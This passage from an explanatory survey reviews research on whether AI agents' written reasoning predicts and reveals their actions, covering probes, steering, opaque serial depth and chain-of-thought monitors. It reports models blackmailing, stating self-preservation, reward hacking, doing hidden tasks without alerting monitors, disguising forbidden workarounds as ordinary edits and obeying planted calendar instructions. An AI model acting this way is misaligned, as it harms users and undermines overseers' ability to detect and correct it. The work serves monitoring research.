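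This gives a reader predicting the next action a reason to weight the stated plan more heavily than the facts listed before it. The facts may still matter to the agent. The experimenters changed them after the model had written its plan, and a false statement introduced before then might have led to a different plan. The edit also missed some statements, such as those that called the file "it".

Artificial edits can also understate how much a sentence matters. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. Inserting sentences that the experimenters wrote or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated in context had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. The lock statements may have had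 little influence partly because the edits clashed with the surrounding text. The swap also used transplanted text but had a large effect.

Macar and colleagues provide separate evidence that plans matter. They had four models regenerate their reasoning from different sentences onward, and compared the outcomes in runs where a sentence's content never reappeared. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing a threatening email, had a comparatively large effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect. A reader that relied on the most alarming sentence could therefore misidentify what drove the action.

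The age of a plan or conclusion also matters. In another experiment with the file locks, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later announcement changed its status to locked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. A reader should therefore rely first on the current step's reasoning, but an old note can help predict the action of an agent that writes nothing new.

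Even with new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. Each time, its reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. A reader could have predicted those moves from the reasoning, even though they all broke the rule.

Mouseli and Moayedi did not test monitoring, so no second model predicted commands from the reasoning or judged whether the commands were safe. Their experiments also used only two fairly small models from one developer, in an environment with four files.

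### Robots and cars that reason before or after acting

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes new reasoning before every ten movements. The model attempted ten tasks in the same tabletop scene, so the picture alone didn't show which task it was supposed to do.

With the correct instruction and its own reasoning, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of episodes. The experimenters then replaced the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". When they replaced the names only in the reasoning, success fell to 76.5%. When they replaced them in the instruction and let the model reason from that, success fell to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model wrote for the correct one, success rose to 59.3%.

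Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points lost. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would be only 5 to 15 points below normal, but it remained 38 points below. The instruction probably still influenced the actions directly, although conflicting texts or the way the experimenters inserted the reasoning could also explain part of the gap. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a shared goal made the choice of action depend less on language, corrupting the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

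In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a driving model depended heavily on its reasoning for one task and very little for another. When the model chose a direction, replacing its reasoning with text that didn't match the scene cut its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong choices, from 72.14% to 11.84%. Keeping the model's own description of the scene and randomly inverting only the direction words cut the score to 16.80%. This is further evidence that much of the reasoning's influence comes from its conclusion.

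When the same model had to draw a path as a series of points, the mismatched reasoning increased its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The model can take a direction from a sentence, but it relies more on the image to place exact points. Choosing a named tool is similar to choosing a direction, and clicking is similar to placing a point, so a large effect on one type of action may not carry over to another.

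#### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues also reversed the order. In the usual arrangement, think-then-act, the model writes its reasoning r from the image v and the prompt p, and then makes its decision d. In decide-then-explain, it makes the decision first:

- Think-then-act: p(r | v, p) · p(d | r, v, p)
- Decide-then-explain: p(d | v, p) · p(r | d, v, p)

In the second formula, the decision doesn't depend on r, so the explanation can't have influenced it. The explanation also comes too late for a reader to use it to predict that action.

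Deciding before reasoning gave slightly better results. The driving model scored 74.50% on directions when it decided first, 72.14% when it reasoned first and 73.49% when it learned and acted without written reasoning. For a robot arm, the success rates under the same three conditions were 69.2%, 67.1% and 62.0%. The models that decided first had also trained that way, so training may explain part of the difference. But one driving model trained on an equal mix of both orders scored 74.04% when it decided first and 71.71% when it reasoned first.

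Better reasoning could close much of the gap, since the think-then-act driving model reached 73.85% when its reasoning was more concise and better organised. A weaker version of the driving model also gained about 5 points from reasoning first. Even so, developers of capable robots may have a reason to make them act before reasoning, which gives a reader no advance warning.

#### Training a model to resist wrong reasoning

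An agent's dependence on its written reasoning can also change with training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test on 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. When the experimenters inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases. After training in evaluating actions, the model followed it in 28.25%. Such training makes an agent harder to mislead, but it may also make the reasoning a less reliable guide to the agent's next action.

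### Tasks that need written steps

The swaps measure whether an agent uses its written reasoning, but not whether it needs to. Korbak and colleagues argued that a Transformer can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses this limit as a number.

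To measure opaque serial depth, researchers treat the model as a network of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. Adding eight numbers, for instance, takes three steps, because the first adds four pairs at once, the second adds the results in pairs, and the third adds the last two. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that a person can read, such as two written tokens.

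For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how long a chain of steps each model can compute without writing anything down. The bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. If a task needs a longer chain, the model must write some intermediate results in its text. Some planning problems need long chains if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true. These results don't show which everyday tasks are hard enough to need such chains, or how much of the possible length a model uses.

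The limit also depends on the model's design. If a model fed its internal values back into itself instead of writing tokens, 1,000 such steps would multiply its opaque serial depth by about 1,000. Whether a step counts as readable can matter as much. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by revising many tokens together over several rounds. The model's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

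*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when a written step counts as readable. Roughly, it counts if the model first learned to produce ordinary text or similar material there, and its developers haven't since added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens represent. Reasoning that becomes garbled during later training still counts as readable. A low depth therefore means that long computations have to pass through the text, but people may still be unable to understand that text.

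By this measure, depth has grown slowly in models with published designs. Sheffield and colleagues note that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is much harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models, and that greater depth may have contributed. The cause is unclear, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Even a low depth is more than enough for a model to make a routine choice without written reasoning, such as not moving a file that the prompt lists as locked. The Qwen models followed their reasoning in the swap, but their design didn't force them to.

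## Actions settled before the reasoning states them

In the file-lock swap, replacing an agent's reasoning often changed its command. The swap doesn't show when the agent chooses a command if its reasoning is left unchanged. The agent might already favour an action when it finishes reading the prompt, or come to favour one while writing, well before the text names it. To find out when this happens, researchers examine the model's activations and the answers it gives when they cut its reasoning short.

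### Probes and steering

At each token, the activations at one layer of a language model form a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and ŷ is the predicted probability of an outcome such as a tool call. Researchers fit the weights to cases with known outcomes and test the probe on other cases. They usually report its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

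A probe leaves the model unchanged, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Activation steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers average the activations from cases with a tool call (μ₊) and from cases without one (μ₋), and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away.

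### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They took the tasks from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which the right response is sometimes not to call a tool, for instance because no available tool fits the request.

A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Scores dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and came close to 1 by the end. The dip may mean that the decision became less settled early in the reasoning, or it may arise because the probe reads the activations at only one token, while the model can also use those at all earlier tokens.

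The probe predicts only whether the model will call a tool, not which tool or with what arguments. In the invoice example, it could forecast a call but not whether the call would be `move_file` or `delete_file`. Its early forecast also differed from the forecast at the end of the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases, either because the reasoning changed the choice or because the early forecast was wrong.

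The table shows how often steering flipped the choice at the highest strength, with 100 test cases behind each figure.

| Model | When2Call, calls prevented | When2Call, calls added | BFCL, calls prevented | BFCL, calls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues summarise the range as 7% to 79%, although the lowest rate at this strength is 11%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the effect was specific to tool calls.

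The experimenters kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the flips don't show that the choice was settled beforehand. The added vector could have influenced every sentence, or the call itself. With reasoning switched off, the same steering flipped Qwen3-4B's choice in only 18% to 29% of cases, which suggests that part of the effect depended on the written reasoning.

#### Reasoning that justified the flipped choice

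In one test, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the model's only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, but that the correct action was still to set the volume to 100, and it made that call.

Two language models classified how steering had changed the responses. They agreed on the category in 161 cases where steering added a call. In 108 of these, the agent's reasoning included invented support for the call, such as a default value or an intention the user hadn't expressed. In another 48, the agent acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

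When steering prevented a call, the reasoning contained invented support in only 4 of 88 cases, but it hedged at length or wavered in 61. For example, Qwen3-4B normally searched for a unisex salon in Pleasanton straight away. Under steering, it considered whether the city name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much and ended by asking the user for more details.

### Whether the probe detects a choice or a situation

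A probe can predict a model's action accurately without detecting the model's choice. If a prompt makes it obvious that a tool is needed, and the model usually calls tools when it needs them, a probe that detects the need will also predict the call.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often called tools they didn't need, even though their activations predicted whether they needed one. The paper labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models could solve directly. Its probe predicted need with an AUROC of 0.936, but would have missed many of these calls if used to predict them.

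Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on what the models did, which is closer to a choice. But if the models mostly called tools when they should, a probe that detected only whether a tool was needed would also have scored well. Cases where a model called a tool needlessly or failed to call one it needed would help show whether the probes detected the choice or the need, but the researchers didn't score those cases separately.

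The same doubt applies more strongly to *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). The paper trained one probe to predict whether the next step needs a tool and another to predict how risky the call would be, ranging from read-only lookups to logins and outgoing messages. The labels came from the reference action in a dataset, so the probes learned to predict what an agent should do next, which may differ from what it does.

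#### Exposure to an attack and compliance with it

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes exposure from commitment in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agent is exposed if the planted text is in its context, and committed if it then makes a call that serves the attacker. In one case, a user asked when the next yoga class was, and text planted in the calendar told the agent to delete a file. Qwen2.5-7B made a call that served the attacker in 141 of 240 attacked cases. Another 40 cases contained no attack.

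A probe was trained to tell the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. It separated attacked cases from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC was only 0.672 for predicting which attacked cases would end in an unsafe call. It raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases and also in all 99 attacked cases where the agent didn't comply. Comparing only successful attacks with clean cases would have made the probe look like an excellent predictor of unsafe calls.

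Sinha then retrained the probe on attacked cases alone. Its score rose to 0.763, and a stronger type of probe reached 0.853, so the activations did contain information about the coming action. The visible text did too, and a simple classifier based on its words and word pairs scored 0.855. When no user task appeared in both training and testing, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. The retrained probes also worked on Mistral-7B (0.896) and OLMo-2-7B (0.912).

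An early signal in the activations may therefore add little to what a trained reader could learn from the context. An untrained reader may do much worse. When Sinha showed Qwen2.5-7B the same context and asked the model how likely it was to comply, its forecasts scored only 0.615.

#### Changing one point before the first word

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the activations at the end of the prompt influence the choice. They switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B so that its first token showed whether it was calling a tool. They then built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb and kept those where the verb decided the outcome. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it.

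Copying the activations at one layer and one position from the first prompt to the second produced a tool call every time. The average difference in activations between such pairs of prompts also worked as a steering vector in long runs from a telecom benchmark, with no change to the request. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size stopped 1.5% of calls and produced none.

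Because this intervention came before any output, it could not have worked by changing earlier text. But the model wrote no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning could have changed the choice.

### A preference that settles halfway through

In their grid world, Okcu and colleagues followed the choice while the reasoning was in progress. They cut gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced an immediate choice each time, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. They define the commitment point as the earliest cut after which the preferred move never changes again:

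k* = min{k : â(k′) = â(k) for all k′ ≥ k}

Here â(k) is the most probable move at cut k. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The text also made a clear commitment in 753 of these decisions, and in all but one of them the preference settled before the text committed, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The median reasoning length was 1,480 tokens.

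The model usually had not settled on a move when it began reasoning. Before it wrote anything, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Its preferred move then changed six times on average before it settled.

Part of the 523-token lead comes from the strict definition of a clear commitment. If an agent concluded that it should go right and then checked whether it could go up, its first conclusion wouldn't count. The text also contained hints before the preference settled. The first mention of a move as a candidate came a median of 30% of the way through the reasoning, and only 37.0% of decisions settled before such a mention.

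Okcu and colleagues also measured how well the model's moves fitted the information it appeared to have. They used probes to estimate which state of the grid the model represented, and inferred how much it valued each state from its past moves. The belief-action gap is

R = max over a of E[g(T(s, a))] − E[g(T(s, aₜ))]

Here T(s, a) is the state reached by taking action a in state s, g is the inferred value of a state, aₜ is the move the agent made, and E averages over the states that are possible according to the probes. R is zero when the agent makes the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values.

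The average gap was 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. This suggests reasoning helped the model act on information it already had, much as it helped the file-lock agents apply a rule to known facts. The estimates are rough, because in states set aside for testing, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning.

### Why the choice still follows the text

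The transplant experiments show that the reasoning text influences the model's preference, even though the preference settles hundreds of tokens before the text commits to a move. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. They did this for 396 pairs, cutting the transplanted reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length.

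At all three cuts, the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to had an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673, compared with 0.129 to 0.165 for the move the model had originally made from the prompt. With 90% of the reasoning in place, the model's top choice matched the reasoning's original move in 68.9% of pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and the reasoning belonged together. The prompt or the conflict between the two texts therefore still had some effect.

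The result for the shortest transplants is puzzling. The model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its own reasoning, but a tenth of the reasoning from another source raised the probability of the matching move to around 0.6. This may be because the transplanted pairs were not typical of all decisions.

A single sentence could also redirect the choice. The experimenters added a remark that a second look at the grid showed that the runner-up move was correct. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The model chose immediately in all of these tests, and a model that went on reasoning might have noticed the mistake and recovered.

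Both findings can hold because text can influence a choice without stating it. Suppose the invoice agent first writes that the archive folder exists and later writes, "I'll move invoices_2025." If someone cut off its reasoning after the first statement, the agent might already choose the move. The choice would then be settled before the agent stated it, but the first statement could have helped settle it. If the agent had instead written that the archive folder was missing, it might have created the folder first.

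A settled preference also didn't change given the text the agent went on to write. Different text could have changed it, as the added sentence changed the model's preference even when it strongly favoured another move.

Editing the activations in the grid world had much less effect than editing the text. Steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens at one layer redirected the choice in 20.8% of cases. The activations still matter, because text can influence a later choice only through them. The edits covered a small part of the model's computation, and the model still had access to the rest of the original reasoning.

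### Decisions that form late

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), an assistant followed a group conversation and had to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Its choice was barely detectable before the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.664, close to the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, but it may have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written, so the high score doesn't show exactly when the choice formed.

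The same model behaved differently after it was trained to answer without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. When a model chooses an action can therefore depend on how developers train and run it, and probably also on the task. The prompt often makes clear whether an available tool fits a request, while deciding whether to interrupt a conversation may take more thought.

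Mendi and Bent removed part of the reasoning to test whether its content mattered. This changed many decisions, but neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those the model made with all of it. The effect of content was modest but statistically reliable.

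The version trained to answer directly was also better at the task. It missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the version that reasoned, and wrongly interrupted only slightly more often. A developer who cared only about performance would therefore choose the version that writes no reasoning.

### How early a reader can predict the action

Before a model writes anything, an operator with access to its activations can sometimes predict whether it will call a tool. An operator without that access who can still run the model can cut the reasoning short and force a choice, as in the grid world. Outsiders usually can't do either with a company's hosted model. None of these studies tested whether a separate reader could predict the action from partial reasoning, so the halfway point in the grid world doesn't show when a second model could predict the action.

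Forecasting an action early leaves more time to check it, but the agent may still choose a different action. In the grid world, even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases. The risk would be higher for an observer at the time, because the model also strongly favoured some moves it later abandoned, and the 8.9% excludes those moments. The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight.

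Waiting for the agent to state its action doesn't remove all prediction errors. When Sun and colleagues told two Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the models often described a call without ever producing a valid one, so a reader would have wrongly predicted a call. The models' accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

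Correctly predicting an action reveals little about its cause. Anyone who read the steered reasoning about "baby Shark" could have predicted the call to `set_volume`, including the value of 100, but nothing in the text showed that the experimenters' vector was behind the call. The prediction would be correct whether the vector changed the text, which then led to the call, or influenced the call directly.

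### Translating activations into text

Some monitors examine an agent's activations to try to avoid relying on its own words. A probe can check the activations for one question chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), produces a description that people can read. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

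During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand.

Sinha tested how well such descriptions predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B would comply with an attack. A classifier using the descriptions scored 0.570, compared with 0.853 for a probe on the original activations. Using three descriptions of each activation instead of one raised the classifier's score to 0.704. Some descriptions invented details, such as a savings balance in the case about the yoga class. The test used one small model and one publicly released translator, so it doesn't measure how well the tools inside AI companies work.

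In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) describes one concern behind the recent change of priorities at Anthropic's interpretability team: monitors of outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team has also invested heavily in investigating incidents such as cyberattacks by AI models on real systems. These investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

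## Monitors that read reasoning compared with monitors that read only actions

Much of the research on reading agents' reasoning tests whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour, which is a different task from predicting the next action. The monitor usually receives the record of a finished run and judges whether the agent misbehaved, for example by cheating on a coding test. Even a monitor that reads only actions doesn't have to predict a `delete_file` call, because the call is already in the record.

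These experiments can still show whether the reasoning contains information that the actions lack, because they test whether the same monitor catches more misbehaviour when it can also read the reasoning. That information is often the agent's motive. If the invoice agent deletes a folder, the call looks the same whether the agent thought the folder was a duplicate or meant to destroy records, but the reasoning before it may show which. Knowing the motive helps a monitor judge the call but does not help a reader predict it, so better detection does not measure how much the reasoning helps to predict actions.

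Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published an early comparison in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They looked for reward hacking in coding tasks, where an agent gets a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning was far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even though the monitor, GPT-4o, was a weaker model than the agent. The comparison covered only one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of task.

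### OpenAI's three kinds of test

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a much broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI also describes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each evaluation, a monitor answers a question about what a model did, and the researchers check the monitor's answer against one they established independently. They do this in three ways.

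In an intervention test, researchers change the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. The monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the answer. This is harder than noticing that the model gave a certain answer, because it requires finding the reason for that answer.

A process test uses a task that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible methods, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. These tests include harmless reasoning, so they remain usable when a model rarely does anything wrong.

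An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor can detect a property of the result that a program or grader can reliably measure. In a coding task, for example, researchers may be able to establish that the model's code exploits a flaw in the scoring, and the monitor has to detect the exploit from the reasoning, the actions or both.

None of these is a simulatability test. The process tests come closest to having the monitor identify what the model did, but the monitor still answers after the model has finished.

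#### How the score works

A monitor can catch every case of cheating by flagging every run, so the score has to take account of false alarms. OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which equals their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it does not flag.

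In an invented example, a monitor reviews 500 runs, and the agent cheated in 100 of them. With access to the reasoning, the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 40 of the 400 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 360/400, or 0.9, so its score, the product of the two rates, is 0.72. With access only to actions, it flags 45 of the cheating runs and again 40 of the honest ones, so its score falls to 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

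A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 400 of the 500 runs correctly but score zero. One that flagged everything would also score zero, and random flagging would score at most 0.25. The score doesn't show which kind of error is more common. A monitor that caught 72% of the cheating with no false alarms would also score 0.72, and a company that had to investigate every alarm would probably prefer it.

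#### What improved detection

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models as fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. A clear exception was a test of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user. Monitors did very poorly at detecting this from the reasoning.

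Longer reasoning generally made detection easier. The agents in these tests often worked on problems that take some thought, so the benefit may be smaller for a routine tool call that follows one or two sentences of reasoning.

Model size also mattered. OpenAI trained a series of models, varying the computing used in initial training by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding. When two models were about equally capable, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may need to write less down. Choosing the smaller model means using more computing when it runs and giving up some capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The evidence on size is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized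 one didn't fit the trend.

Monitors also improved with more computing. When several models monitored GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones generally did better, and those that could reason did better when they reasoned for longer. In a test with o4-mini as the agent, extra effort by the monitor improved its results faster when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it could read only the actions. One explanation is that a monitor soon finds all it can in a list of actions but can keep finding more in a long piece of reasoning by reading it more closely.

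The researchers also asked the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, with the original prompt, reasoning and answer still in its context. The agent reasoned again before replying, and monitors that read this new reasoning detected more, especially when the agent's original reasoning was brief. Asking repeatedly helped further. Monitors that read only the agent's replies improved less, so the new reasoning revealed more than the replies did. These results are preliminary, and follow-up questions can't help predict the action they ask about because they come after it.

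### Lower scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the same tests on a newer model for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. All three versions of the monitor received the task inputs. One also received the reasoning, another received the actions, tool results and outputs, and the third received everything.

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that read only actions. But monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning and more often left it empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote long reasoning.

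In a few environments, Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's even when it was long. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra wrote down appeared independent of the patient. On impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when both models reasoned at length. When the reasoning was shorter, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. A reader might predict the edit from either description, but a monitor would find the violation more easily in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

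Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the reasons varied by environment. In two environments, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra hid the leaks less well. In two more, the difference came mainly from the monitor's errors on GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is more open.

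OpenAI also says that a model's reasoning is most useful to a monitor when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. If a model does badly on a test, for example, a monitor may not be able to tell from its actions whether the model lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Reasoning is less useful for catching many highly destructive actions, which are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag on their own.

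### METR's tests with a second task

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how well monitors detected agents doing a hidden second task. Each agent received a main task, such as finding the number of votes in an Austrian election, and a second one to complete without alerting the monitor. The second tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a list to installing software with a severe security flaw. There were only six main tasks and nine second tasks.

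Each monitor knew about the main task but not the second one. It read the whole run and estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something else. METR set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs in which the agent did only the main task. The table shows the share of completed second tasks that monitors caught, averaged over the monitors.

| Agent | Reasoning hidden from the monitor | Reasoning visible to the monitor |
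|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These are the figures as METR corrected them in July 2026. Earlier versions gave a much larger improvement for GPT-5, from 30% to 88%.

The smaller improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have causes other than less informative reasoning. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but had GPT-5's in full. Monitors without access to the reasoning also caught Claude more often than GPT-5, which left less room for improvement, and the two agents' results come from different selections of runs. The thresholds are also uncertain. Even with 120 runs of the main task alone, a 5% rate depends on about six runs, and some of the confidence intervals for individual pairs of agent and monitor were about 50 percentage points wide.

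GPT-5, used as a monitor, caught nearly every run with the longer and more conspicuous second tasks. It tended to miss runs in which the agent could do most of the second task in its reasoning. For example, an agent asked to count the fruit in a list can count in its reasoning and then only has to write a number in a file, which looks innocent. Access to the reasoning should help most in these runs.

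METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as a complete account of how the model reached its answer. A monitor can learn from incomplete reasoning if the agent needs that reasoning to do the task.

Some monitors correctly identified what the agent had done but still misjudged it. In one run, the agent downloaded and ran a tool that looks for security weaknesses in a computer. GPT-4o detected this but judged it could be part of the main task, which was to get another language model to reveal a secret. Extracting the agent's actions more accurately wouldn't have fixed this error, because GPT-4o had identified the action and judged it by the wrong standard.

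Including the reasoning also makes the record longer, and 23% of the runs didn't fit in GPT-3.5 Turbo's context. METR counted these runs as unsuspicious, which makes that monitor look worse when it is given more information. METR planned to split long records into pieces.

### MonitorBench and looped models

*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an open benchmark built by researchers outside the large companies, contains 1,514 cases across 19 tasks. Each case includes a factor designed to decide the model's answer, and the monitor has to detect whether the model relied on it. Detection was better when the model had to reason through the factor to reach its answer, which fits Korbak and colleagues' argument about necessity. Scores tended to be lower for more capable models. Reasoning can also become less informative under some conditions, and scores on some tasks fell by up to 30%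 in stress tests.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used eight of these tasks and give the formula for the score. Its purpose is to allow for answers that the model would have reached anyway. Suppose the factor is a user's correct guess at the answer:

effect = P(correct with the guess) − P(correct without it)

minimum share = effect / P(correct with the guess)

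score = min(share flagged / minimum share, 1)

If a model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 50% without it, the effect is 0.30, and the minimum share of correct answers that depended on the guess is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. If the monitor finds reliance on the guess in 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.30/0.375, or 0.80. If it finds reliance in 37.5% or more, the score is 1.

Unlike g-mean², this score does not penalize false alarms, so the two measures are not comparable. A monitor that always reported reliance on the guess would score 1. The estimate for each question is also rough, because the researchers ran the model only four times per condition. Three correct answers with the guess and two without it would count as a positive effect, though the difference could easily be chance.

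The October 2026 study examined whether a model's design affects how much its reasoning reveals. A looped model passes its internal values through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and normally uses each four times, which makes 192 layers of computation per token, or 384 with eight loops. Looping therefore lets the model do more computation between written words. Opaque serial depth is meant to measure how much of this computation a model can do. Outsiders had speculated that GPT-6 Astra was a looped model and that this explained its lower scores.

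The table shows scores for the smaller Ouro-1.4B in one of the stress tests, on the three tasks where extra loops clearly reduced them.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

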